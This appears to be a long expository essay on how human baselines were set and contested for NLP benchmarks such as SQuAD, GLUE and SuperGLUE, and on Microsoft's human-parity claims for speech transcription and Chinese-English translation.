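*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) reports how well people do when they know what kind of answer SQuAD requires. The graduate students and postdoctoral researchers on the team first answered 500 training questions each and compared their answers with the gold labels. They then answered about 1,000 of the development questions and averaged an F1 of 95.1%, almost four points above the official human score.

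No system had matched people by this standard in 2018. XLNet, a language model from Google and Carnegie Mellon University, matched their score of 95.1% in May 2019, about 16 months after the announcements and eight months after systems passed the official F1 score. The comparison is approximate, because XLNet's score comes from the hidden test questions and the human score comes from the development set. The readers were also motivated researchers, so 95.1% does not describe a typical person. It is more useful for judging how much systems could still improve.

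### Questions without an answer

Merity's objection applied to the test as much as to the systems. Every SQuAD question had an answer in its passage, so a system could choose the phrase that looked most relevant. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, June 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which removed that guarantee by adding 53,775 unanswerable questions that crowdworkers had written to look answerable. One paragraph mentions an unnamed treaty of 1937 and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the treaty's name, and a careless reader might highlight the act. On such questions, a system earns full marks for abstaining and nothing for any other response.

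They also changed how they measured people:

| | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Human answer | One person's | Majority vote of 4.8 people on average |
| Suggested time per question | 24 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Pay per hour | $9.00 | $10.50 |
| Human exact match | 82.3% | 86.9% |
| Human F1 | 91.2% | 89.5% |

Tied votes went to an answer over an abstention and to a shorter answer over a longer one. The gap between people's exact match and F1 shrank from 8.9 points to 2.6. Voting helps narrow it by favouring the most common phrase. Nearly half of the test questions also have no phrase to highlight, so nobody can lose points on them by highlighting a few words too many or too few. The human F1 score fell slightly even though people had more time and voting could correct individual mistakes, presumably because the new questions were harder.

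The trivial baseline, always abstaining, gives an F1 of 48.9%. The best system that Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang tested scored 66.3%, closer to that baseline than to the human score. The same design had scored 85.8% on SQuAD 1.1, only 5.4 points below the human score. However, some of the new labels were wrong. Of 100 supposedly unanswerable questions that the researchers checked by hand, 7 had an answer.

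Systems passed the new human F1 score in March 2019, after ten months, whereas the old one had lasted 25 months from the first leaderboard entry. Progress was by then very fast, and the more careful human baseline did not slow it. But it made the result easier to interpret, since a system could no longer beat the human score just because one hurried person had highlighted an extra word. Later accounts could easily misreport how the scores were produced. The AI Index, for example, says the human baseline came from people answering multiple-choice questions, which SQuAD does not have.

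### Distracting sentences

Etzioni's objection, that small changes to a paragraph broke the systems, had experimental support before the 2018 announcements. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one sentence to the end of each SQuAD passage. The sentence resembled the question but did not answer it. They made it in four steps:

1. Change the question's meaning by swapping in opposites and similar names or numbers. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
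2. Choose a false answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar and discard any sentence that conflicts with the right answer.

Step 4 left up to five versions of a sentence. In the main experiment, Jia and Liang tried all of them on each system and scored the system on its worst answer. The average F1 score of sixteen systems fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. The human score, based on a majority vote of three crowdworkers, fell from 92.6% to 79.5%.

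The sentences misled people less often than that 13-point drop suggests, because counting only the worst of several attempts lowers the score of anyone who makes occasional slips. A group that errs at random on 5% of questions will make at least one error in five attempts on 23% of them. Jia and Liang therefore ran a second version with a single sentence chosen at random. People then lost only 3.4 points, while the sixteen systems lost about 29 on average. This comparison is fairer, and it shows a larger gap between people and machines.

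On the unaltered passages, a vote of three crowdworkers scored 92.6%, which also helps to explain the official human score. The vote beat the official score by only 1.4 points, while Miller and colleagues' practised readers beat it by 3.9. Knowing which phrases the gold labels tend to include may have helped more than voting did.

### Old failures cited against new systems

In 2017, Jia and Liang tested systems that had learned to answer questions almost entirely from SQuAD. Models such as BERT, which first learn from large amounts of general text, appeared the next year, but researchers kept citing the 2017 result as evidence about current systems. Samuel Bowman, a computational linguist, objects to this in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* and gives the F1 scores of two newer models on the same altered passages. The table adds the human scores.

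| Passages | People (vote of three, 2017) | ReasoNet ensemble (2017) | BERT-Base (2018) | XLNet-Base (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.6 | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| With one random sentence | 89.2 | 50 | 72 | 77 |
| With the worst of up to five sentences | 79.5 | 39 | 64 | 69 |

With one random sentence added to the passage, the shortfall from a perfect score fell from 50 points to 23 in two years. XLNet-Base still lost 12 points, compared with 3.4 for people, but a reader who knew only the 2017 figures would have thought the weakness far worse than it was. Bowman gives the example of an award-winning 2020 paper that cited Jia and Liang for a claim that "current deep learning systems" behave unpredictably on unfamiliar kinds of text.

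Outdated comparisons were common elsewhere too. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed the weaknesses of pretrained models. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five examined only BERT. On one test of working out what a pronoun refers to, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model, DeBERTa, scored 96%. Bowman accepts that careful analysis takes time and that exaggerated claims of success also do harm. But he worries that literature reviews will compare the successes of the newest systems with the failures of much older ones. He also worries that researchers who understate what systems can do will lose credibility and be less prepared for the effects of better systems.

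Critics can avoid the problem by testing the best systems available, as Miller and colleagues did. They ran more than 100 systems from the SQuAD leaderboard, including XLNet, on new questions that crowdworkers wrote using nearly the original procedure.

| Source of the new passages | Average drop for systems (F1 points) | Drop for people (F1 points) |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* articles | 3.8 | 0.1 |
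| Reddit posts | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

XLNet and the practised readers both scored 95.1% on the original SQuAD, but on the Amazon reviews XLNet scored 81.7% and the readers 92.1%. Because people did nearly as well as before, ambiguous questions and bad labels cannot explain most of the systems' losses. Training on several question-answering datasets did not always help, but the best systems trained this way beat every SQuAD-only system on the Reddit and Amazon questions, though they still scored below people.

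## GLUE and SuperGLUE: crowdworkers as the human standard

GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks for testing general-purpose models such as BERT, came out in 2018. Unlike SQuAD, it had no common human score at launch. Its tasks ask about single sentences or pairs of sentences, and a system's GLUE score is its average over the nine. Some tasks had published human figures, but these did not all measure the same thing. For RTE, an inference task, they were agreement rates between annotators, ranging from 80% to 97%. For CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, linguistics PhD students had voted on 200 sentences. The best GLUE score rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 by late May 2019, but nobody knew how far that was from human performance.

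### One procedure for nine tasks

Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, hired crowdworkers to supply the missing score and used the same procedure for every task:

1. Each worker practised on 20 items, five to a page, and could reveal the gold labels at the bottom of each page. Anyone who got less than 65% right could not continue.
2. Five workers answered each of 500 random test items. WNLI has only 147 test items, and they answered 145 of those.
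3. The majority vote became the human answer. STS-B asks for a rating of how similar two sentences are, so there the researchers averaged the five ratings.

The pass mark was deliberately low. Someone guessing at random on a two-choice task would pass about 13% of the time, and workers could change their answers after seeing the labels. Workers earned an average of $7.60 an hour for the practice and $17 an hour for the test.

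| Task | Training items for systems | People | BERT | BigBird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 8,500 | 66.4 | 60.5 | 65.4 |
| SST-2 (is the film review favourable?) | 67,000 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 95.6 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 3,700 | 80.8 | 85.4 | 88.2 |
| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 7,000 | 92.7 | 87.6 | 89.5 |
| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 364,000 | 80.4 | 89.3 | 89.6 |
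| MultiNLI (inference) | 393,000 | 92.0 | 86.7 | 87.9 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 108,000 | 91.2 | 92.7 | 95.8 |
| RTE (inference) | 2,500 | 93.6 | 70.1 | 85.1 |
| WNLI (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 634 | 95.9 | 65.1 | 65.1 |

The CoLA and STS-B figures are correlations, on which guessing scores about 0, and the other figures are accuracies. People averaged 87.1 over the nine tasks, compared with 80.5 for BERT and 83.9 for BigBird, a BERT variant that held the record at the time.

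People beat both systems on six tasks, but their 3.2-point lead over BigBird in the average came entirely from WNLI, a set of 145 questions about pronouns. On the other eight tasks, BigBird averaged 86.2 and people 85.9.

The lead disappeared within about six weeks. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that XLNet had a GLUE score of 88.4 by early July 2019, and that the best accuracy on WNLI had risen from the 65.1% in the table to 90.4%. A gain of that size on one task adds 2.8 points to a nine-task average, so it could account for more than half of the 4.5-point rise in the record score.

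### Quora: labels that the instructions could not explain

QQP consists of pairs of questions from the website Quora. BERT beat people by 8.9 points on accuracy and by 12.6 points on F1, which here measures how well each found the duplicates. It seems odd that people would be so much worse at recognising when two short questions mean the same thing.

The difficulty was in the labels. Nangia and Bowman had no access to the material used to create the dataset and could not work out simple rules from the labels. Some of the labels in the 25 random pairs they print are hard to reconcile. "How do you prepare for a job interview?" counts as a duplicate of a question about a *first* job interview, although the second question is narrower. But a question about which European countries offer Indians mostly free university education does not count as a duplicate of one about which countries offer Indian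 students free education. A worker who followed a consistent rule on whether narrower questions are duplicates would get one of these two pairs wrong.

BERT had 364,000 labelled pairs from which to learn regularities in the labels. Its score of 89.3% shows that such regularities exist, so the human score was well below the ceiling. BERT's 8.9-point lead mostly reflects familiarity with Quora's labels and is poor evidence that it understood the questions better than people did.

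Even on the pairs where all five workers gave the same answer, that answer differed from the gold label 10.6% of the time, while BERT's differed only 7.5% of the time. Agreement among the workers therefore did not guarantee that they had understood the labelling rule.

### WNLI: a task that looked broken

WNLI comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences with pronouns that a reader can interpret only with everyday knowledge. In one item of this type, Mark tells Pete many lies about himself, Pete puts them in a book, and the text adds that "he" should have been more truthful. WNLI turns this into an inference problem, where the task could be to decide whether the text implies that Pete should have been more truthful. It doesn't, because Mark was the one lying.

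When Nangia and Bowman wrote, no system on the leaderboard had scored above 65.1% on WNLI, the score from always giving the most common answer. Several research teams suggested that a problem with the task caused their poor scores, and BERT's developers left out what they called "the problematic WNLI set".

People got 139 of the 145 items right, one of the highest human scores on GLUE. The task was therefore feasible, and the systems' poor results were due to the systems themselves or their training data.

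But the suspicion had some basis. Wang and colleagues explain that sentences from WNLI's training set often reappear in its development set with a different conclusion and the opposite label. A system that memorised the 634 training items could therefore score far below chance on the development set, which would look like a bug to its developers. A human score cannot reveal this problem, because people don't learn the task from the training set. It can still show that the items are worth further work. Researchers soon reached 90.4% by automatically generating extra training examples.

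### Two checks on the comparison

Unclear instructions lower people's scores more than those of a system trained on thousands of labels, while difficult items can lower both. To separate the two effects, Nangia and Bowman rescored people and BERT using only the items on which all five workers agreed.

| Items | People | BERT | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87.1 | 80.5 | 6.6 |
| All five workers agreed | 93.7 | 83.5 | 10.2 |

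On these items, people also overtook BERT on MRPC and QNLI, so they trailed it only on Quora. Nangia and Bowman conclude that imprecise guidelines had lowered the human scores on MRPC and Quora.

That explanation is plausible, but the check favours people, because they are usually right on the items where they agree, whatever the quality of the instructions. In the earlier voting example, each of the five workers was right 80% of the time, and their majority vote was right 94.2% of the time. When all five agree, they are right 99.9% of the time. An equivalent test for BERT would keep only the items on which five separately trained copies agreed. Without such a test, we can't tell how much of the extra 3.6 points came from unclear instructions and how much came from selecting items on which people agreed.

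The other check reduced BERT's advantage in training. Nangia and Bowman retrained it on at most 5,000, 1,000 or 500 labelled items per task.

| Labelled items per task | GLUE score | QQP | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, full training sets | 80.5 | 89.3 | 86.7 |
| BERT, at most 5,000 | 75.8 | 82.2 | 76.4 |
| BERT, at most 1,000 | 70.7 | 77.8 | 66.5 |
| BERT, at most 500 | 68.5 | 75.4 | 61.8 |
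| People, 20 practice items | 87.1 | 80.4 | 92.0 |

On Quora, BERT needed between 1,000 and 5,000 labelled pairs to match people who had practised on 20. On MultiNLI, it was 30 points behind people when trained on only 500 examples. People did about equally well on MultiNLI and RTE, but BERT scored about 16 points lower on RTE, which has far fewer training examples. BigBird, which was trained on both datasets together, scored only about 3 points lower on RTE.

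The small-data scores may be somewhat too low, because Nangia and Bowman used the training settings that BERT's developers had published and did not report looking for better ones for small datasets. A strong baseline would include that tuning, which could have raised BERT's scores, though probably not by enough to close a 30-point gap.

### How much practice is fair

Nangia and Bowman call their human score conservative because people might do better with more practice. On CoLA, the linguistics students had scored 71.3, which was 4.9 points above the crowdworkers. On SQuAD, researchers who first studied 500 training questions beat the official human score by almost four points. Both groups also differed from crowdworkers in education and motivation, so practice may explain only part of their higher scores.

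Giving people as much practice as the systems is impractical. At ten seconds per question pair, one person would need about 1,000 hours to go through Quora's training set. Giving a system only 20 examples would be easy, but the comparison would still be unequal, because people have a lifetime of experience with language and a pretrained model has processed more text than anyone could read.

How many labelled items people should see before the test depends on the claim being made. To test whether a system learns a new task as quickly as people do, researchers should give both the same labelled items. By that standard, BERT was far behind. If the claim is that a system reads as well as people do, people need enough practice to learn the labelling rules, because losing points to an arbitrary convention isn't evidence of poor reading. Researchers could show them labelled items in batches and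 start the test once their scores stopped rising.

Twenty items may be nearly enough for SST-2, where people scored 97.8 and the labels mean what a newcomer would expect. Twenty was clearly too few for Quora. Using the same procedure for every task makes the nine human scores easier to compare, but it puts people at a greater disadvantage on some tasks than on others.

### SuperGLUE

Wang and colleagues introduced SuperGLUE in 2019 because so little room was left on GLUE. Its score, like GLUE's, is an average, but over eight harder tasks, including RTE and a new version of the pronoun task without the misleading split. The team received about 30 task proposals and tested both BERT and people on many of them before choosing.

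When choosing tasks for SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues rejected those on which BERT came close to people or beat them. On PAWS, a test of recognising paraphrases, BERT scored 91.9% and people 84%. On a set of insincere Quora questions, BERT's F1 was 67.2 and people's was 66.7. Rejecting such tasks was a sensible way to leave room for improvement, but it guaranteed a large gap at launch, when people averaged 89.8 and the best BERT system 71.5. Because Wang and colleagues chose tasks partly for BERT's poor performance on them, the 18-point gap overstates how far BERT trailed people on language tasks in general.

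Four of SuperGLUE's eight human scores came from earlier papers, including Nangia and Bowman's for RTE. For the rest, crowdworkers practised on up to 30 items, and only those who completed at least five and scored at or above the median could take the test. They then answered 100 test items per task, or all 146 for the pronoun task, and five workers again voted on each item. The median rule is much stricter than GLUE's 65% threshold, so the scores come from votes among the better half of the crowdworkers.

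Systems passed the human score of 89.8 about a year and a half after SuperGLUE's launch. *DeBERTa* (2020), the paper on Microsoft's model of that name, reports that a single model reached 89.9 on 29 December 2020 and that an ensemble had 90.3 by 6 January 2021. Google's T5 + Meena had also passed the human score by then, with 90.2.

| Task | Items people answered | People | DeBERTa ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
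| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 100 | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| CB (does the writer believe a statement?) | 100 | 97.4 | 96.7 |
| COPA (picking a cause or an effect) | 100 | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| MultiRC (which of several answers are right?) | 166 | 66.9 | 76.0 |
| ReCoRD (a name missing from a news story) | 10,000 | 91.5 | 94.3 |
| RTE (inference) | 500 | 93.6 | 93.2 |
| WiC (is a word used in the same sense twice?) | 300 | 80.0 | 77.5 |
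| WSC (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 146 | 100.0 | 95.9 |

The AI Index cautioned that passing the human average did not mean passing people on every task, and people were still ahead on five of the eight. DeBERTa's 0.5-point lead depended on MultiRC, much as the human lead on GLUE had depended on WNLI. Without MultiRC, people averaged 93.1 and DeBERTa 92.3.

Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, used the geometric mean, which gives low scores more weight, and put people back in first place, ahead of DeBERTa by 88.7 to 87.6. The ranking changed because they also included two diagnostic tests that do not count towards the official score, not because of the new formula. People did much better than DeBERTa on both tests. The ordinary average of the same ten results also puts people first, by 89.4 to 88.3, while the geometric mean of the official eight puts DeBERTa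 first, by 89.9 to 89.1.

SuperGLUE had little left to measure, whether humans or models were ahead. Bowman, who had helped create the benchmark, saw no reason to think it could detect further progress "beyond a small remaining margin", according to VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*.

### The 2023 audit

By 2023, the human baseline had fallen to eighth place on the SuperGLUE leaderboard. Declerck and colleagues examined how researchers had obtained the human scores and argued that the conditions put people at a disadvantage and helped systems. The problems they raised would not all bias the comparison in the same direction, and they measured few of the effects.

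| Complaint | Likely effect on the human score | Did the audit measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| People answered as few as 100 items | Noise in either direction | No, but it can be calculated |
| Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour | Lower where pay was low | No |
| Some gold labels are wrong | Lower, but systems may lose points too | No, it gives examples only |
| WiC uses an average and most other tasks a vote | Lower on WiC than on the others | No |
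| Papers say little about the people and their instructions | Unknown | No |

Small samples make the human scores imprecise, but they don't bias the comparison toward people or models. On BoolQ, people answered 100 of 3,245 items, so their score of 89% has a margin of error of about six points, far more than DeBERTa's lead of 1.4 points. Sampling error on BoolQ and WiC alone gives the human average across all eight tasks a margin of nearly one point. DeBERTa led that average by half a point, which is too little to establish whether it was better than people.

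Low pay probably lowered some human scores. The $3.60 rate comes from ReCoRD, and Declerck and colleagues suggest that it could help explain why systems beat people there by so much. However, nobody repeated the test at a higher rate, and ReCoRD's question selection favoured people. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) report in *ReCoRD* that workers correctly answered only about half of the candidate questions. For the development and test sets, the researchers kept a question only if two workers had both answered it correctly. They had already removed the 68% of the original questions that a machine reader could answer.

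Filtering removed many ambiguous questions, as intended, but it must also have removed sound questions that a hurried worker got wrong. ReCoRD's human score could therefore be too low because of the pay or too high because of the filtering. SuperGLUE's version of CB is filtered similarly, keeping only items with more than 80% agreement between annotators.

Some of the label errors are obvious. A BoolQ passage describes shower gel as an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the gold label is that washing your hair with it is bad. In one MultiRC item, "Mass of the object" is labeled correct and "The object's mass" incorrect. Another gives an art collector's age at death as 81, but "80 years old" is labeled correct and "81" incorrect.

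Such labelling errors favour machines only if they follow a pattern that a system can learn. Declerck and colleagues believe they found one in CB, where a statement after "I don't think" is usually labelled false. They object that not believing something is different from believing the opposite, and say that such patterns confuse people. But people matched 98.9% of the CB labels, so the pattern can't have confused them much.

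The audit gives no error rate for any task, because its examples come from searching the data for problems. Some of these examples are also debatable. One is the label "yes" for the question of whether a redback spider's bite can kill. The passage says redback bites have caused no deaths since an antivenom became available, which suggests they can be fatal without it.

The audit includes a small WiC experiment in which Declerck and colleagues asked 25 people at a conference in Copenhagen to judge six items. The majority matched the gold label on only three. The original annotators had averaged 80% on 300 random items, so these six were probably much harder than usual. All three mismatches are also among the audit's examples of doubtful labels. The experiment confirms that those items are debatable, but it can't show how many other WiC items are.

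The audit also notes that, on some tasks, systems scored lower on Nangia and Bowman's unanimous items than on the full test, and takes this as a sign that systems had learned quirks of the data. The clearest drop was BERT's, from 65.1 to 59.3 on WNLI. But BERT had done no better on WNLI than always giving the most common answer, so the drop probably means only that this answer was less common among the unanimous items.

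There is better evidence for unequal training. The leading systems had learned from each task's full training set, such as BoolQ's 9,427 questions, while people had at most 30 practice items on the tasks where Wang and colleagues measured human performance themselves. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) reports that DeBERTa's SuperGLUE average was more than 20 points lower when it saw only a few examples of each task, which would put it far below the human baseline.

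Declerck and colleagues mention a similar result for ChatGPT in early 2023. Given no examples, it scored 86.8 on BoolQ, 85.2 on RTE and 64.6 on WiC, below people on all three. They set these scores aside because none was superhuman, but ChatGPT was tested under conditions closer to people's than any system on the leaderboard was.

The audit concentrates on conditions that put people at a disadvantage. It describes the majority votes and the median rule without counting them as advantages, and it does not discuss how Wang and colleagues chose the tasks. These choices all favoured people, and nobody measured their effects either, so we can't correct the human score by simply adding a few points.

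Declerck and colleagues recommend training people properly, paying them more and publishing each person's answers so that others can calculate an average instead of a vote. They found no good evidence that the systems were better than people, but they acknowledge that without a fairer test they could not claim that people were still better than the systems.

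## Claims of human parity in speech transcription and translation

GLUE and SuperGLUE used crowdworkers for their human baselines, while researchers in speech transcription and translation have compared systems with professionals. Microsoft claimed human parity in transcribing English telephone calls in 2016 and in translating Chinese news into English in 2018. Other researchers then tested both claims on the same material and reached different answers because they changed how the transcribers worked or how raters judged the translations.

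### Word error rate

The usual measure of transcription quality is the word error rate. A program lines up a transcript with a reference transcript, which serves as the gold label, and counts the words that the transcript substitutes (S), deletes (D) and inserts (I). If the reference has N words, then

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a caller says "I was going to call him" and the transcript reads "I is going call him now". The transcript has "is" for "was", leaves out "to" and adds "now". That makes three errors for six spoken words, a word error rate of 50%. A lower rate is better. Every error counts the same, so writing "a" for "the" raises the rate as much as getting a date wrong.

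For years, researchers cited 4% as the human error rate in transcribing telephone conversations. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, found that the number came from a "personal communication" and that nobody could explain its basis, so they had people transcribe the test recordings. The human perplexity of 12 that researchers used as a benchmark for next-word prediction was similarly of unknown origin.

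### Two human scores for the same calls

The recordings come from a US government evaluation in 2000 and have two parts of about 21,000 words each. In the Switchboard part, strangers discuss an assigned topic. In the CallHome part, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

Xiong and colleagues wanted to measure the error rate of professional transcribers on an ordinary working day. Microsoft already sent dozens of hours of audio to a transcription company every week, so one week they added the test recordings to the batch without comment. One person transcribed each recording from scratch, and a second listened and corrected the result. The transcribers were given the same short, single-speaker segments as the system, which kept the voices separate but left out the other side of the conversation.

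IBM researchers thought Microsoft's human error rate was high. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), Saon, Kurata and colleagues had the transcription company Appen choose three transcribers for the quality of their past work and familiarise them with the transcription guidelines. Each worked alone, listened to the audio three or four times, and spent 12 to 14 hours on each hour of audio. A fourth, senior transcriber then checked all three transcripts. *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021) adds that these transcribers, unlike Microsoft's, knew about the experiment.

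| Word error rate (%) | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| IBM's transcriber 1, after the check | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| IBM's transcriber 2, after the check | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| IBM's transcriber 3, after the check | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5 | 10.3 |

Microsoft's speech recognition system made about 20 fewer word errors than Microsoft's transcribers on Switchboard and about 65 fewer on CallHome. But it made 14% more errors than IBM's best transcriber on Switchboard and 62% more on CallHome, so the claim of human parity fails.

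IBM reported only its best transcriber as the human score, which favours humans in the comparison. The three transcribers' error rates average 5.3% on Switchboard and 7.4% on CallHome, and Microsoft's system still has a higher error rate on both. The choice of transcriber matters on Switchboard, where the margins are small enough that IBM's system beat transcriber 1. It doesn't matter on CallHome, where even the weakest transcriber had an error rate of 8.7% before the check, well below either system's.

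The senior transcriber's check removed at most 0.9 of the 4.5 points between the two human scores, and Microsoft's procedure also had a second pass, so most of the difference must come from who the transcribers were and how carefully they worked on the first pass. Microsoft's transcribers left out many more words. On CallHome they dropped "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, compared with 20 and 18 for IBM's best transcriber. The ten most frequently dropped words account for 444 deletions in Microsoft's transcripts and 135 in IBM's, a difference that accounts for 1.4 of the 4.5 points. Xiong and colleagues suggest that their transcribers may have preferred to leave out words they were unsure of, or were under pressure to work fast. They also cite earlier work on similar calls, in which very careful transcription had an error rate of 4.1% to 4.5% and quick transcription 9.6%.

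Both human scores are sound, but they measure different things. Microsoft's is a good estimate of the accuracy a customer gets from a commercial transcription service, and its system had matched that. IBM's is closer to the accuracy people can reach when they take their time, and it is the better guide to how much systems could still improve.

Switchboard was also an easier test for the systems than it looked. Saon and colleagues point out that 36 of its 40 speakers also appear in the standard training recordings, some of them in as many as eight conversations. Only 15 of the nearly 2,000 hours of audio that IBM trained on came from CallHome. The error rate of IBM's best transcriber was 1.7 points higher on CallHome than on Switchboard, while that of IBM's system was 4.8 points higher. Xiong and colleagues had noted that their system's scores almost exactly matched people's on both Switchboard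 and CallHome, as if the same calls were hard for both, but that match disappears when the transcribers are more careful.

### What Microsoft claimed about translation

Translation has no equivalent of the word error rate that works near the human level, because one sentence can have many good translations. Hassan, Aue and colleagues therefore relied on human raters in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018). They considered defining parity as a bilingual person judging the machine's translation to be equivalent to a human one. They chose a second definition, under which a machine has reached parity on a set of texts if the difference between its quality scores and those of the human translations is not statistically significant.

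The researchers used the 2,001-sentence Chinese–English news test from the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), an annual competition. Bilingual crowdworkers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, in random order, and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The researchers occasionally included a deliberately damaged translation and discarded the work of anyone who failed to mark it down.

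| Translation | Average score | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's best research system | 69.0 | 1 |
| New human translation, from scratch | 68.5 | 1 |
| Google Translate output corrected by people | 67.3 | 2 |
| Sogou, the best system of the 2017 competition | 62.3 | 3 |
| The competition's own human translation | 62.1 | 3 |
| Microsoft's public system | 56.0 | 4 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 | 4 |

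Translations in the same group do not differ significantly. The best research system and the new human translation are both in the first group, and Hassan and colleagues based their claim on that.

By the same definition, Sogou had already reached parity with the human translation that the competition supplied. Hassan and colleagues knew that translation contained errors, and they ordered a new one that scored 6.4 points higher. The new translation made parity harder to reach, and the difference in scores shows how much a parity claim depends on which human translation a system has to match.

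Two groups re-examined the claim within months, using the translations that Hassan and colleagues had released. In 2020 they published further experiments together.

### Single sentences and whole articles

Microsoft's system translated each sentence without seeing the ones around it. A human translator reads the whole article, but raters who see isolated sentences in random order can't give credit for that. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk tested whether this way of rating had hidden a difference between the human and machine translations in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018).

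Professional translators with an average of 13.7 years of experience compared the human translation with the output of Microsoft's best system, side by side. Some saw the Chinese text and chose the more accurate translation, while others saw only the English and chose the better-written one. Everyone judged both single sentences and whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences.

| Question | Unit | Machine better | Tie | Human better |
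|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Sentence | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Accuracy | Article | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency | Sentence | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency | Article | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

Professional raters had no significant preference between the human and machine translations when they judged the accuracy of single sentences, as in Microsoft's study. When they judged whole articles, they significantly preferred the human translation.

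The two conditions need to be compared directly, because a significant result in one and a non-significant result in the other would not by itself prove that context mattered. Leaving out ties, raters chose the human translation for 86 of 189 sentences (46%) and 104 of 178 articles (58%). If the ratings are independent, a difference that large would arise by chance in only about one in 80 studies. Small sentence-level preferences adding up over an article can't explain the difference either, because raters slightly favored the machine on single sentences.

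Some of the errors can't be detected by reading one translated sentence at a time. In an article about an app, the human translator used the name "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Elsewhere, the machine translated the name of a Hong Kong festival as the "2016 Python Cultural Festival", which a rater who sees only that sentence in English has no reason to mark as wrong.

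Raters preferred the human translation for fluency even when they judged single sentences. Microsoft asked its raters only about meaning, so its finding of parity depended on that choice of question as well as on the missing context.

The study was small, and Läubli and colleagues had to discard the sentence judgements of two of the four raters for each question because those raters had also seen the sentences in whole articles. Agreement between raters was also low, with kappas of 0.13 to 0.32.

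### Professional and amateur raters

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) compared two professional translators with three language-technology researchers who were native speakers of Chinese. All five ranked the human, Microsoft and Google translations of each sentence. They worked through each article in order and could see the Chinese sentences before and after the current one. A statistical method then converted the rankings into scores, where higher is better and zero has no special meaning.

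| Raters (texts written in Chinese) | Human | Microsoft | Google | Human significantly ahead of Microsoft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two professionals | 2.25 | 1.20 | −3.46 | Yes |
| Three researchers | 1.32 | 0.94 | −2.27 | No |

The researchers supplied more judgements than the professionals (2,088 against 1,785), so a shortage of judgements cannot explain why their preference wasn't significant. They also agreed with each other less, with a kappa of 0.13 compared with 0.25 for the professionals. Those figures cover only the first 18 articles, because one researcher stopped there. Over all 49 articles, the gap is smaller, with kappas of 0.20 and 0.27 respectively.

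Toral and colleagues take this to mean that amateurs overlook subtle errors and are too lenient with machines. Their examples support that. When one clumsy human translation left out a word, both professionals ranked Microsoft's version higher, but one of the researchers saw no difference. Still, five people are too few to separate the effect of training from that of other traits. One of the professionals was a native English speaker and none of the researchers was, which could matter as much as training in judging whether an English sentence reads well.

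The evidence that raters' expertise affects the comparison is weaker than the evidence that context does. In the study by Läubli and colleagues, even experienced professionals found no significant difference in accuracy between human and machine translation when they saw only single sentences.

### Source texts that were already translations

Only half of the 2,001 Chinese sentences were originally written in Chinese. The competition's organisers took the other half from English news and had people translate it into Chinese, so that one test could be used for translation in both directions. Microsoft's system then translated the translated half back into English.

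Translated text tends to be simpler and more regular than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. Toral and colleagues confirmed that the two halves differ. In samples of equal length, the text originally written in Chinese had a 13% higher ratio of distinct words to total words. They then compared the rankings for the two halves, using all five raters.

| Original language of the text | Human | Microsoft | Significant difference? |
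|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.94 | 1.20 | Yes, in favour of the human |
| English | 0.77 | 1.06 | No |

Toral and colleagues found the same pattern in the ratings that Hassan and colleagues had published. In a statistical model of all those ratings, the human translation led by about 5 points out of 100 on texts originally written in Chinese (p = 0.06), but had no lead on texts originally written in English. When Toral and colleagues analysed only the ratings for texts originally written in Chinese, the human lead was significant at the 5% level. This is the most informative of the re-examinations because it changed only the choice of items. The raters were still Microsoft's crowdworkers, judging single sentences for meaning alone. However, the result is borderline, and one of the two models fell just short of significance.

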